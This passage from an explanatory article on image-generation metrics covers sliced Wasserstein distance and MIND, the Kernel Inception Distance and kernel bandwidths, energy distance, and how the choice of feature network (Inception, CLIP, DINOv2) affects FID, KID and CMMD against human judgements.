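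The sliced distance is a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance, not an approximation to it. Bischoff and colleagues point out that it does not converge to the Wasserstein distance even with unlimited images and directions. Suppose one cloud in d dimensions is a copy of the other, shifted by a distance δ. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is δ². Projecting onto a random direction keeps only part of the shift, so the squared sliced distance, which averages over all directions, is δ²/d. In 2,048 dimensions, that is 2,048 times smaller.

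This division by d is harmless if every comparison uses the same features, since it rescales all the scores equally. But when the clouds differ along only a few directions, the sampling noise doesn't shrink along with the score. Bischoff and colleagues compared 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian with 10,000 from a copy with one coordinate shifted by one unit. As they raised the number of dimensions from 5 to 1,000, the sliced distance between the two distributions became indistinguishable from the distance between two samples of the same distribution. It did much better when the distributions differed in every dimension. Multiplying the score by d doesn't help, because that multiplies the noise too. Choosing better directions, such as those along which the two sets differ, can help, but the result then depends on how the directions are chosen.

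Slicing also loses differences that affect many features but cancel out along a typical line. Suppose all 2,048 features are uncorrelated Gaussians with variance 1 in the reference set, while in the generated batch half of them have variance 1.8 and the other half 0.2. The Fréchet distance is then 432. A random direction mixes the features almost evenly, so the variance of the projected batch is nearly always between 0.95 and 1.05. The squared sliced distance is therefore about 0.00016, or about 0.3 after multiplying by 2,048. Real feature vectors are less extreme, but two distances that are both zero for identical distributions can still give very different weight to the same error.

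Slicing can speed up the mixture distance as well. Piening and Beinert replaced the Fréchet distances between individual Gaussians with sliced ones, which need no matrix square roots. For mixtures of five Gaussians fitted to Inception features, this cut the computation time from about 11 minutes to about 20 seconds. They also added noise and blur to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that FID and the mixture distances rose in much the same way as the damage increased. That is weak evidence that mixtures are unnecessary, since noise and blur also change the mean and covariance, which FID already compares.

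### From image patches to feature vectors

Evaluators used slicing on images before they used it on Inception features. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), which introduced a way to train GANs on images of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, used slicing to check both the fine detail and the overall layout of generated images. The researchers split each of 16,384 images into versions at different scales, from 16 by 16 pixels up to full size, so that each version held the detail missing from the smaller one. They cut 128 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from every version, then computed the sliced distance between real and generated patches at each scale, using 512 directions.

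On 128-pixel faces, the average distance fell from 9.28 for the baseline to 2.96 for the final model (in thousandths), and the pictures were clearly better. An older score that measures only how much the generated images differ from each other hardly changed.

*How good is my GAN?* (2018) judged the patch method to be of limited use for comparing a range of GANs, because many of them did not produce high-resolution images. The sliced distance itself has spread to other fields. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) lists its use for checking climate models against reference data.

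### The Monge Inception Distance

Berthet and colleagues brought slicing and Inception features together in the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), named after Gaspard Monge. It is the squared sliced Wasserstein distance multiplied by 3d:

MIND = (3d / nM) × the sum, over M directions u and n ranks j, of (sort(u·X)_j − sort(u·Y)_j)²

X and Y are the two batches of feature vectors, and sort(u·X)_j is the j-th smallest projection of batch X. For Inception features, 3d is 6,144. The recommended number of images is 5,000.

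The factor of 3d brings the values close to the scale of FID, so that people used to FID can read them. The d cancels the division by d that comes with slicing. Berthet and colleagues checked this by cutting the Inception vectors down to various lengths, and the relation between the unscaled sliced distance and FID kept a form that supports a factor proportional to d. To fit the 3, they trained a diffusion model on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images and compared MIND on 5,000 images with FID on 50,000 at successive points in training. With a factor of about 6,000, the two were close late in training, though MIND was higher at the start.

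The factor of 3 therefore depends on the kinds of error that one diffusion model made. If a generated batch differed from the reference set only by a shift, or only by the same change of spread in every direction, the sliced distance times d would already equal FID for Gaussian features, and MIND would be three times FID. In the example with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, MIND would be about 1 and FID 432. A MIND of 5 is not equivalent to an FID of 5, so the two scores don't belong in the same column of a table.

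Berthet and colleagues recommend using between 100 and 1,000 directions. Results with 100 were almost as good as with 1,000, while 10 were clearly too few, and beyond 1,000 the variance hardly fell. Because the feature space has 2,048 dimensions, even 1,000 directions leave some shifts that are perpendicular to all of them and don't change the computed score. A generator is unlikely to make exactly such an error by accident, but a score of zero guarantees equal distributions only if it is the average over all directions.

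Despite its name, MIND works with any feature extractor, including audio and video networks. The factor of 3 was fitted on Inception features, so MIND values computed on another network's features won't necessarily be close to the Fréchet distance on those features.

Berthet and colleagues measured the running cost on a TPU v4, a Google chip for machine learning, starting from feature vectors that were already computed. They compared MIND with FID and with an MMD, the kernel distance behind KID, here with a Gaussian kernel:

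- **Time.** MIND on 5,000 images was more than a hundred times faster than FID. The operation counts are not that different, so the gap probably comes mostly from FID's matrix square root, which is hard to split across the parts of a chip, while each direction in MIND can run on its own.
- **Memory.** MIND on 5,000 images needed less than a tenth of the working memory of either FID or MMD. An MMD needs a table of similarities between all pairs of images, which has 25 million entries for 5,000 images. MIND still needed the least when they counted the memory that holds the feature vectors.

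These figures exclude most of the work in an evaluation, which is generating the images and running them through the network. The time this takes is proportional to the number of images, so most of the saving depends on whether MIND on 5,000 images can replace FID on 50,000.

MIND has the practical drawback that it can't be computed from the statistics files many groups download for FID, which hold only the mean and covariance of the reference set. Computing it requires the reference feature vectors themselves, or their sorted projections along a fixed set of directions.

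Berthet and colleagues also define a *sliced FID*, which averages the one-feature formula (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² over random directions. It needs no sorting and no matrix square root, but like FID, it is zero whenever the means and covariances match. MIND responds to skew, heavy tails and separate peaks because it uses sorting.

In the table below, n is the number of images in each batch, d the number of features and M the number of directions.

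| Distance | What it compares | Computing cost | Does zero mean equal distributions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Wasserstein | The whole distributions | Time about n³, with a table of n² costs | Yes |
| Fréchet (FID) | Means and covariances | Time about nd² + d³, with matrices of d² entries | No, only equal means and covariances |
| Sliced Wasserstein (MIND) | The distributions of the projections onto random lines | Time about Mn(d + log n), with n numbers per batch for each line | Yes for the average over all directions, but not for a finite number of them |

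## How does the Kernel Inception Distance work?

Unlike the Wasserstein distances, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) does not match points. It is a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages.

### From averages to a kernel

A simple way to compare two sets of numbers is to choose a few functions and check whether each has the same average on both sets. On the two-point reference set {−1, 1} from the earlier sections, the function x averages 0. It averages 1 on batch A, {0, 2}, and 0 on batch B, {−2, 2}, so it detects the shift in A but not the extra spread in B. The function x² averages 1 on the reference set, 2 on A and 4 on B, so it detects both errors.

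For a given list of functions, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared gaps between each function's two averages. With x and x², it is 1² + 1² = 2 for A and 0² + 3² = 9 for B. Bischoff and colleagues build up the MMD in this way and point out that telling every pair of distributions apart would take infinitely many functions. Even a finite list soon becomes unmanageable, since 2,048 features give about 1.4 billion distinct products of three features.

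We can avoid writing out the list. For one function f, the squared gap is (average of f over the first set − average of f over the second set)². Multiplying this out gives the average of f(x)f(x′) over pairs within the first set, plus the same average within the second set, minus twice the average of f(x)f(y) over pairs with one point from each. Only products of the function's values at two points appear. If k(x, y) stands for the sum of f(x)f(y) over all the functions on the list, then

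MMD² = average of k(x, x′) within the first set + average of k(y, y′) within the second set − 2 × average of k(x, y) between the sets

The function k is called the *kernel*. For the functions x and x², it is k(x, y) = xy + x²y². Other kernels have a short formula that stands for a very long list of functions, so a program can use the formula alone. The kernel measures similarity, since k(x, y) is large when the functions take large values of the same sign at both points. If both sets come from the same distribution, an image is on average as similar to images in the other set as to other images in its own, and the three terms cancel.

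Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the MMD as the largest gap between a function's averages over the two sets, for any function in a chosen class. The Wasserstein-1 distance has the same form, but its class contains every function whose slope never exceeds 1. The MMD's class contains weighted sums of the functions on the kernel's list, with squared weights that add up to at most 1. The best function in this class has a formula, so it doesn't have to be searched for, as a Wasserstein critic does. Its value at a point t is proportional to the average similarity of t to one set minus the average similarity of t to the other. With the list x and x², the best function for batch B is a multiple of t².

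### The definition of KID

Bińkowski and colleagues defined KID as the squared MMD between Inception feature vectors, with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

Here d is the number of features, 2,048, and dividing by it turns the sum of products x·y into an average.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* gives two reasons for choosing KID's cubic polynomial kernel. The kernel has no parameter to tune, since it is the default polynomial kernel in the Python library scikit-learn. The paper also trained generators to minimise an MMD with other kernels, and scoring those generators with the kernel they were trained on could have favoured them. It argues that KID suits Inception features better than FID's Gaussian does, because about 2% of the features are exactly zero.

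The two-point batches have d = 1, so the kernel is (xy + 1)³. In the reference set, each point has a similarity of 8 to itself, and the two points have a similarity of 0 to each other, so the average over all four ordered pairs is 4. The other averages work the same way:

| Batch | Pairs used within each set | Within the reference set | Within the batch | Between the sets | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
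| A (shifted) | All pairs | 4 | 32 | 7 | 22 |
| B (spread out) | All pairs | 4 | 49 | 13 | 27 |
| A (shifted) | Only pairs of different points | 0 | 1 | 7 | −13 |
| B (spread out) | Only pairs of different points | 0 | −27 | 13 | −53 |

The upper two rows treat the points as the complete distributions, so the results, 22 for A and 27 for B, are exact. The lower two rows treat the same points as samples and use the *unbiased estimator*, as KID does. This estimator leaves out each point's similarity to itself, which is usually high and doesn't measure how alike two independent images are. Including it makes each set look more uniform than it is, which increases the distance.

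The unbiased estimator can give a negative result, even though the squared distance it estimates cannot be negative. Suppose the reference distribution takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and a generator produces 0 and 2 with equal probability. The true squared MMD is 22. If we draw two points from each and apply the unbiased formula, the result can be anything from −19 to 135 depending on the draw, but the average over all possible draws is exactly 22. The −13 in the table is the result when each value comes up once. The all-pairs formula never gives a negative result, but its average over the same draws is 39.5 rather than 22.

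A good generator can have a slightly negative KID for the same reason. If the true distance is zero, the estimates must average zero, so some of them fall below it. A negative KID means that the sample shows no difference from the reference set, and a KID of −0.0002 is not meaningfully better than one of 0.0001. Papers report the squared MMD instead of its square root partly because a negative estimate has no real square root.

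### Subsets, software and units

With 50,000 images in each set, the three tables of similarities that the MMD needs have 7.5 billion entries in total. Bińkowski and colleagues recommend computing KID on small subsets and averaging the results. In their experiments they took 1,000 images from each set, computed the estimate, and repeated this 100 times. That takes 300 million similarities, 25 times fewer than the full tables need. The average is unbiased because each estimate is unbiased.

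These numbers became the defaults in common software. Lightning AI's TorchMetrics documentation page, *Kernel Inception Distance*, lists 100 subsets of 1,000 images, a degree of 3, a constant of 1, and a scale of one over the number of features. The program returns the mean and standard deviation over the subsets. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between subsets, so it overstates the uncertainty in their mean.

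MMEditing, a library for image editing and generation, also defaults to 100 subsets of 1,000 images, but it contains code for the all-pairs formula too, which includes each image's similarity to itself. Two programs that report "KID" can therefore give different numbers for the same images if only one uses that formula. Subset size matters much more with the all-pairs formula, because its bias is inversely proportional to the number of images in the subset.

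KID values are small. In *Kernel distances between distributions for generative models*, Arbel, Bińkowski and colleagues (2019) compare two generators of celebrity faces with KIDs of 0.006 and 0.022. Many papers multiply KID by 1,000 to avoid the zeros, and would print these as 6 and 22. A KID of 6 and a KID of 0.006 may therefore be the same score, so a reader has to check the column heading.

### The moments that KID compares

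The kernel hides a list of functions, and for KID we can recover the list. Write u for x·y/d. Then

(u + 1)³ = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³

Each power of u is a kernel in its own right:

- The constant 1 contributes nothing, because its average is 1 in all three terms of the MMD and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.
- The product x·y is the sum of x_i y_i over the features, so its functions are the features themselves. Its squared MMD is the squared distance between the two mean vectors.
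- The square (x·y)² is the sum of (x_i x_j)(y_i y_j) over all pairs of features. Its functions are the products of two features, and the averages of these are the second moments.
- The cube (x·y)³ does the same with products of three features, which gives the third moments.

Adding the parts with their coefficients gives an exact formula for the true KID:

KID = (3/d) × ‖difference in means‖² + (3/d²) × ‖difference in second moments‖² + (1/d³) × ‖difference in third moments‖²

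where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all entries. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, derive this identity and confirm it numerically. It also holds for the all-pairs estimate, with the moments of the two samples in place of the true ones.

We can check the formula on the two-point sets. The first, second and third moments are 0, 1 and 0 for the reference set, 1, 2 and 4 for batch A, and 0, 4 and 0 for batch B. For A the formula gives 3 × 1² + 3 × 1² + 4² = 22, and for B it gives 3 × 0² + 3 × 3² + 0² = 27, as before.

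There are d means, d² second moments and d³ third moments, counting every ordering, so the factors 1/d, 1/d² and 1/d³ turn the sums into averages. KID is three times the average squared difference in the means, plus three times the average squared difference in the second moments, plus the average squared difference in the third moments. KID values are small because of this averaging. If the squared distance between the two mean vectors is 10, it adds 10 to FID, but the mean term of KID is only about 0.015.

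These are *raw* moments, meaning averages of products of the features themselves, not of their deviations from the mean. Batch A has the right spread and skew, and only its centre is wrong, yet most of its score of 22 comes from the third-moment term. Raw moments also make KID depend on where zero lies. If we add 1 to every point in both the reference set and batch B, the Wasserstein and Fréchet distances between them do not change, but the squared MMD with KID's kernel rises from 27 to 108. With Inception features this causes no ambiguity, because everyone uses the same network, which fixes the zero point.

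The scale of the features also matters. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the typical size of u for pairs of CIFAR-10 images in Inception features is 0.144. At that value, 3u is 0.43, 3u² is 0.06 and u³ is 0.003, so 3u, the term that compares means, is much larger than the other two. These values measure similarities between images rather than differences between sets, so they don't settle which term dominates a given KID. But they suggest that the third-moment term, which is the reason for using a cube, has little influence unless the sets differ strongly in skew. In VGGish, a network for audio, u is typically around 20,000. The constant 1 is then negligible and the kernel is effectively u³, so KID values from VGGish and Inception are not on a common scale.

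KID uses a cubic kernel, so it compares moments only up to the third and can't detect a difference that lies only in higher ones. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that a polynomial kernel of degree p retains moments up to order p. With p = 1 and no constant, the MMD is the distance between the means. With p = 2, it compares means and second moments, the same information that FID uses, but weights them differently. Gretton and colleagues note that such a kernel can't separate two distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ only in kurtosis.

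### The Gaussian kernel and its bandwidth

A kernel whose MMD is zero only for identical distributions is *characteristic*. The best-known example is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ sets how fast it falls. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, explain why this kernel has no blind spot. For feature vectors of length 1, which CLIP produces after rescaling, the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²) equals a constant times the sum of 2ⁱ(x·y)ⁱ/i! over all whole numbers i from zero upwards. It contains a polynomial kernel of every degree, so it compares every moment, and it costs no more to compute than KID's kernel. They use a Gaussian kernel in CMMD, their own score on CLIP features.

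The higher moments get very little weight, however, because i! grows quickly. In that series, the coefficient is 2 for the first power, about 1.3 for the third and less than 0.0003 for the tenth. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) points out that both kernels compare moments with different weights, and that a kernel can be useful without being characteristic.

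Gretton and colleagues compared a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and gave both the same mean and variance. Both distributions are symmetric about zero, so their third moments are also zero, and KID's kernel would not distinguish them. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 0.5, the best function had one sign at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more weight, and the other sign in between. The function therefore also shows where the distributions differ.

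The drawback is that someone has to choose σ. Bischoff and colleagues explain that the MMD shrinks to zero at both extremes. When σ is tiny, every point is similar only to itself, and when σ is huge, all points look alike. In between, the choice can reverse a ranking, as the exact values for the two-point sets show:

| Bandwidth σ | Batch A (shifted) | Batch B (spread out) | Closer to the reference set |
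|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.45 | A |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.053 | B |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 0.00065 | B |

The bottom row follows a general pattern. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that for a wide bandwidth the squared MMD is close to the squared distance between the means divided by σ², which is 1/100 for batch A. Differences in covariance enter only at the next order, 1/σ⁴. With a very wide Gaussian kernel, the MMD therefore compares almost only the means, even though in theory it is zero only for identical distributions. They also found the ranking problem in real data. Among fifteen pairs of music collections, the pair that was second furthest apart at a narrow bandwidth ranked fifth at the usual one.

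The usual way to choose the bandwidth σ is the *median rule*, which sets σ to the median distance between points in the two sets combined. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) estimates that σ² is then about twice the total variance of the features, and considers the rule a reasonable default. The rule adapts to the scale of the features, but it doesn't guarantee a good bandwidth.

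Setting the bandwidth to the median distance can also cause trouble if we do it separately for each generator. In the two-point example, pooling the reference set with batch A gives a median distance of 1.5, and pooling it with batch B gives 2.5. With these bandwidths, the squared MMD is 0.14 for A and 0.09 for B, so B looks better. But if we use a bandwidth of 1.5 for both, B's squared MMD rises to 0.28 and A looks better. B's wider spread had increased its bandwidth, which lowered its squared MMD. Computing the bandwidth once from the reference set avoids this problem.

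An experiment by Radzikowski and Modrzejewski on Inception features of CIFAR-10 shows how much the bandwidth matters on real features. They took two separate samples of 780 real images, changed one of them, and ran a permutation test to see whether the MMD detected the change. One change shifted the mean slightly. The other rotated the cloud about its centre, which alters the correlations between features but leaves the mean and total variance unchanged. The rotated cloud was at least as far from the original in Wasserstein-2 distance as the shifted one. With the median rule, the Gaussian kernel detected the shift in all 20 runs and the rotation in 3 of 20. When they reduced σ² to a twentieth of the median squared distance, it detected the rotation in 26 of 50 runs. At a fiftieth, the kernel was too narrow and detected even the shift in only 3 of 20 runs.

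The median rule did find the rotation in every run once each sample had 10,000 images, so the wide kernel is sensitive to it, but the signal is weak compared with the sampling noise.

Some methods combine several bandwidths instead of choosing one. When Bińkowski and colleagues trained generators on the MMD, they summed Gaussian kernels with six bandwidths from 2 to 80. They also used the *rational quadratic kernel*, (1 + ‖x − y‖²/2α)^(−α), which is equivalent to a mixture of Gaussian kernels with many bandwidths. It falls off more slowly than a Gaussian, so distant points still affect the result, and it gave better results in training. For the evaluation score, they kept the cubic kernel, which gives every laboratory the same settings.

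### The energy distance

Another option has no bandwidth at all. The *energy distance* uses plain distances between points:

energy distance = average distance between the sets − ½ × average distance within the first set − ½ × average distance within the second set

For both two-point batches this is 0.5, the same as the Sinkhorn divergence's limit for large ε with plain distance as the cost.

Statisticians developed energy distances, and machine-learning researchers separately developed MMDs. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that the two are equivalent. The energy distance is a squared MMD with the kernel ½(‖x − z‖ + ‖y − z‖ − ‖x − y‖), where z is any fixed point. Two points are similar under this kernel if they are close to each other compared with their distances from z. The choice of z does not affect the result. Conversely,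 the MMD of any kernel is an energy distance for some generalised notion of distance.

The kernel is characteristic when it uses distance raised to any power strictly between 0 and 2, including plain distance (power 1). With a power of 2, it is no longer characteristic because the energy distance then depends only on the difference between the means, as does the Sinkhorn limit with squared distance.

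The three sets from the first section, which have the same mean and variance, show how the kernels differ. The Gaussian column uses σ = 1, and the sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Pair of sets | KID's cubic kernel | Gaussian kernel | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked and lopsided | 2.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Two-peaked and long-tailed | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Lopsided and long-tailed | 2.25 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

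With a single feature, the characteristic kernels separate every pair easily. With thousands of features and a limited number of images, this advantage can mostly disappear. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski cite a proof by Changbo Zhu and Xiaofeng Shao that in high dimensions, tests based on the energy distance or a Gaussian kernel mainly detect differences in the mean and variance of individual features. The proof also suggests measuring distance by summing the absolute differences across features instead of taking the straight-line distance. In the rotation experiment, a kernel that falls off exponentially with distance detected the rotation in 5 of 20 runs with straight-line distance and in all 20 with summed absolute differences.

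## What does the pretrained network decide?

Every distance described so far compares feature vectors, so it can only detect differences between images that those vectors preserve. If two sets of images have the same distribution of feature vectors, then FID, KID and even the exact Wasserstein distance are zero, however different the images look. With a Gaussian kernel, the kernel distance is zero only if the two distributions of feature vectors are equal, but the distributions of images may still differ.

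Inception-v3 discards information even in its last steps. Just before the final pooling layer, the network holds 2,048 maps, each an 8-by-8 grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern is present in each part of the image (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022, *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*). The pooling layer averages each map into a single number, which produces the feature vector. Shuffling the 64 values in a map would not change the average, so the vector records how much of a pattern an image contains but not where it is. Some layout information remains, because each of the 64 values already depends on a large part of the image.

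### How the networks learn their features

The details a network keeps depend on its training images and the task it learned. Inception-v3 learned to sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct label for each photograph more likely. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that only one linear step separates the network's 2,048 features from its scores for the 1,000 categories. Nothing in the training preserves details that don't help to tell the categories apart. ImageNet has several categories for cats but none for a person or a face.

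OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and their captions. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for its caption. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The image features can therefore reflect anything that captions commonly describe, instead of a fixed list of categories.

Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without labels or captions. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different views of the same image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for the whole image and for small patches. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The student can succeed only if its output depends on what the two views have in common. *FD-DINOv2* is the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features.

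| Network | Training images | Task | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | About 1.3 million labelled photographs | Choose among 1,000 categories | 2,048 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 400 million images with captions | Match images with captions | 768 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 142 million images without labels | Give matching outputs for two views of an image | 1,024 |

ViT-L/14 is a large vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

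### Traces of the ImageNet categories

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied which parts of an image affect FID. FID is defined only for sets of images, so they computed the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and measured how strongly FID responded to the network's activity in each part of it. In generated images of faces, the most influential regions were mostly outside the face and matched the object that Inception had recognised, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap.

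If FID depends on such objects, getting their proportions right should lower it without improving a single picture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception put in each ImageNet category. They then drew images from a generator and discarded any that fell into a category that was already full, until the counts matched. On five collections of images, FID fell by between 8% and 11%. For faces from the FFHQ collection they also computed the Fréchet distance on the features of other networks:

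| Features | Random generated images | Matched category counts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 4.70 | −11.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet categories | 6.11 | 5.59 | −8.5% |
| SwAV, trained on ImageNet without labels | 1.42 | 1.41 | −0.7% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | −0.7% |

The selection used Inception's categories, so a drop in the first row was likely. The drop for ResNet-50 is more informative, because that network was not used in the selection and shares only the ImageNet categories with Inception. A real improvement in the pictures should also have lowered the CLIP distance by more than 0.7%.

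A generator can gain the same advantage by accident. Some GANs use a discriminator that starts from an ImageNet-trained network, which can pass on ImageNet-like details to the generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that one such GAN, a version of FastGAN, reached an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, although people rated its images lower.

Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023), in *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, found the same with faces from the CelebA-HQ collection. The ImageNet-assisted GAN had a better FID than a diffusion-based GAN called DDGAN, 6.36 against 7.64, though its faces had more visible deformities. Human judges had an error rate of 20.0% for the ImageNet-assisted GAN and 32.5% for DDGAN, where a higher rate means more convincing images. FD-DINOv2 also ranked DDGAN ahead, at 200 against 686. When Veeramacheneni and colleagues retrained Inception to recognise 40 facial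 attributes instead of ImageNet categories, the Fréchet distance ranked DDGAN ahead too, at 3.15 against 5.60.

Another example uses three photographs, two of one man and one of another. The two pictures closest together in Inception's feature space showed different men, because Inception classified both as "microphone". It classified the remaining picture as "groom".

In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan tested which changes to a face affect a network's features most. They generated 1,427 plain faces and made edited copies that each differed in one attribute, such as a hat, longer hair or a darker skin tone. They then built pairs of image sets in which a chosen share of the faces differed in that attribute, and computed the Fréchet distance between the sets with each of six networks. In a second test, they blurred one region at a time in real photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet, with or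 without labels, responded most to hats. They barely responded to wrinkles, frowns or blurred eyes. A generator that always smeared the eyes could therefore have nearly the same FID as one that drew them properly.

Training on faces did not fix this by itself. A network trained to classify race, age and gender from faces and another trained on FFHQ faces without labels both failed to register blur confined to the eyes, nose or mouth. A face-recognition network did register it, probably because those regions help to identify a person. CLIP responded to every change. Kabra and Balakrishnan note that their edits were not perfectly isolated, since a generator that adds a hat may also change something else.

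Developers can also train a network on specialised images such as medical scans, with diagnoses as the labels or radiologists' reports as the captions. Such a network may register details that no ImageNet category depends on, but the face experiments suggest that its training task would still determine which details it keeps. For example, a network trained to detect broken ribs might ignore the texture of the lungs.

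Specialised training also needs enough data. Veeramacheneni and colleagues retrained Inception on 3,600 photographs of wheat and rye with nutrient deficiencies. This did not produce meaningful features, and the ranking of the generators remained biased. Many medical image collections are also small.

General networks respond to obvious damage in medical images. Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, damaged chest X-rays in 30 ways, with noise, blur, compression and other distortions at five strengths each. With 1,000 images, FID and the CLIP-based distances exceeded sampling noise for 29 of the 30, and the DINOv2-based distances did so for all 30. But blur and noise are much easier to detect than a missing lesion, so this result does not show that the features capture what a radiologist looks for.

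### What people see

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, made the strongest case for replacing Inception, using an experiment on human judgement. They collected images from 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, LSUN bedrooms or FFHQ faces. Each participant judged whether images were real or fake, in a mix of 100 from one generator and 100 real ones. Participants first practised on 40 images, and they learned the correct answer after every image. At least 25 people judged each generator, and in total 1,036 people gave 207,000 answers.

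The *human error rate* is the share of images that people wrongly judged to be real or generated. A rate of 0.5 would mean that people could not tell the two apart. The best generators reached 0.44 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 on bedrooms, 0.33 on ImageNet and 0.30 on faces. GANs often had the better FID, even though diffusion models fooled people most often on every collection except faces, where the two did about equally well.

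The table shows the rank correlation between each distance and the human error rate, calculated from the published scores so that 1 means the distance gives the same order as people do.

| Images | Number of generators | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

On CIFAR-10 the generators range from very poor to very good, so almost any sensible distance ranks them mostly correctly. On ImageNet and bedrooms, the FID ranking has no useful relation to the human one, while the FD-DINOv2 ranking comes close to it. On faces, FD-DINOv2 did no better than FID, and it ranked InsGen, a GAN that fooled people second most often, sixth out of nine. Each collection has so few generators that one or two can change a correlation a lot, so the difference between 0.42 and 0.38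 isn't meaningful. The differences on ImageNet and bedrooms are too large to dismiss for that reason.

The bedroom generators show what happened in detail:

| Generator | Type | Human error rate | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Kernel distance on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | Diffusion | 0.387 | 2.20 | 59.6 | 0.13 |
| iDDPM | Diffusion | 0.297 | 4.54 | 166.2 | 0.45 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 0.267 | 5.18 | 229.8 | 0.65 |
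| StyleGAN | GAN | 0.217 | 2.65 | 239.8 | 0.72 |
| Unleashing Transformers | Transformer | 0.209 | 3.58 | 440.0 | 1.48 |
| Consistency model | Consistency | 0.155 | 8.27 | 429.0 | 1.66 |
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 0.148 | 1.79 | 547.6 | 2.05 |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 0.142 | 2.23 | 636.4 | 2.43 |

Diffusion-Projected GAN has the best FID, but people identified its images as generated more often than those of all but one of the other models. Both projected GANs use a discriminator built on a pretrained network, so its low FID may reflect the accidental advantage that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues described.

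Stein and colleagues found that variety did not explain the mismatch between FID and human judgments. It could have, because people judged realism one image at a time, while FID also measures variety, so a realistic generator with little variety should fool people and still get a poor FID. They measured variety with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. For example, the variety of GigaGAN's images was further from that of the real ones than most diffusion models' was, yet GigaGAN had a better FID than most of them.

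The objection does hold for one model. Stein and colleagues tested a diffusion model, DiT, with normal and with strong guidance. Strong guidance made the images more convincing, raising the human error rate from 0.286 to 0.330, but much less varied. The Vendi score within a category fell from 14.2 to 5.6, compared with 15.9 for real images. FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, which ranked the strongly guided model last of the eleven, while FD-DINOv2 rose only from 79 to 99, which ranked it second. Someone who needs variety might reasonably prefer FID's ranking here, and a high correlation with human error rates partly reflects a greater weight on realism.

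### CMMD and the Muse experiment

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues changed both the network and the distance. Their score, CMMD, is the squared MMD between CLIP features, computed with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ = 10 and multiplied by 1,000 for readability. Like KID, it uses the unbiased estimator.

They tested it on Muse, a text-to-image model that builds a picture in several rounds of refinement. One version ran all the rounds (24 for a small image and 8 to enlarge it), and the other stopped early, after 20 and 3. Raters compared the two versions' images for 1,633 prompts, three raters to each pair, and preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened one in 6.9%. The distances, measured against 30,000 photographs from the COCO collection, came out as follows:

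| Version of Muse | FID | KID | CMMD | Preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 21.40 | 0.0105 | 0.721 | 92.5% |
| Stopped early | 18.42 | 0.0080 | 0.951 | 6.9% |

FID and KID both gave better scores to the version that people liked less, and only CMMD matched the raters' preference. But the raters saw images for a list of test prompts, which included illustrations and art, while the distances used images for COCO captions. The raters also chose the better-looking picture, which isn't necessarily the one that looks more like a COCO photograph.

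Damaging images deliberately avoids this problem. Muse's images can be stored as a grid of codes, and Jayasumana and colleagues replaced each code with a random one with a probability of 20%. The images became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD correctly worsened, rising from 0.721 to 1.190.

It is tempting to credit the Gaussian kernel. But a very wide kernel compares little besides the means, as the previous section explained, and a bandwidth of 10 is very wide for CLIP feature vectors, which have length 1 and so are never more than 2 apart. Expanding the kernel in powers of x·y gives

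CMMD ≈ 9.9 × ‖difference in means‖² + 0.05 × ‖difference in second moments‖² + much smaller terms

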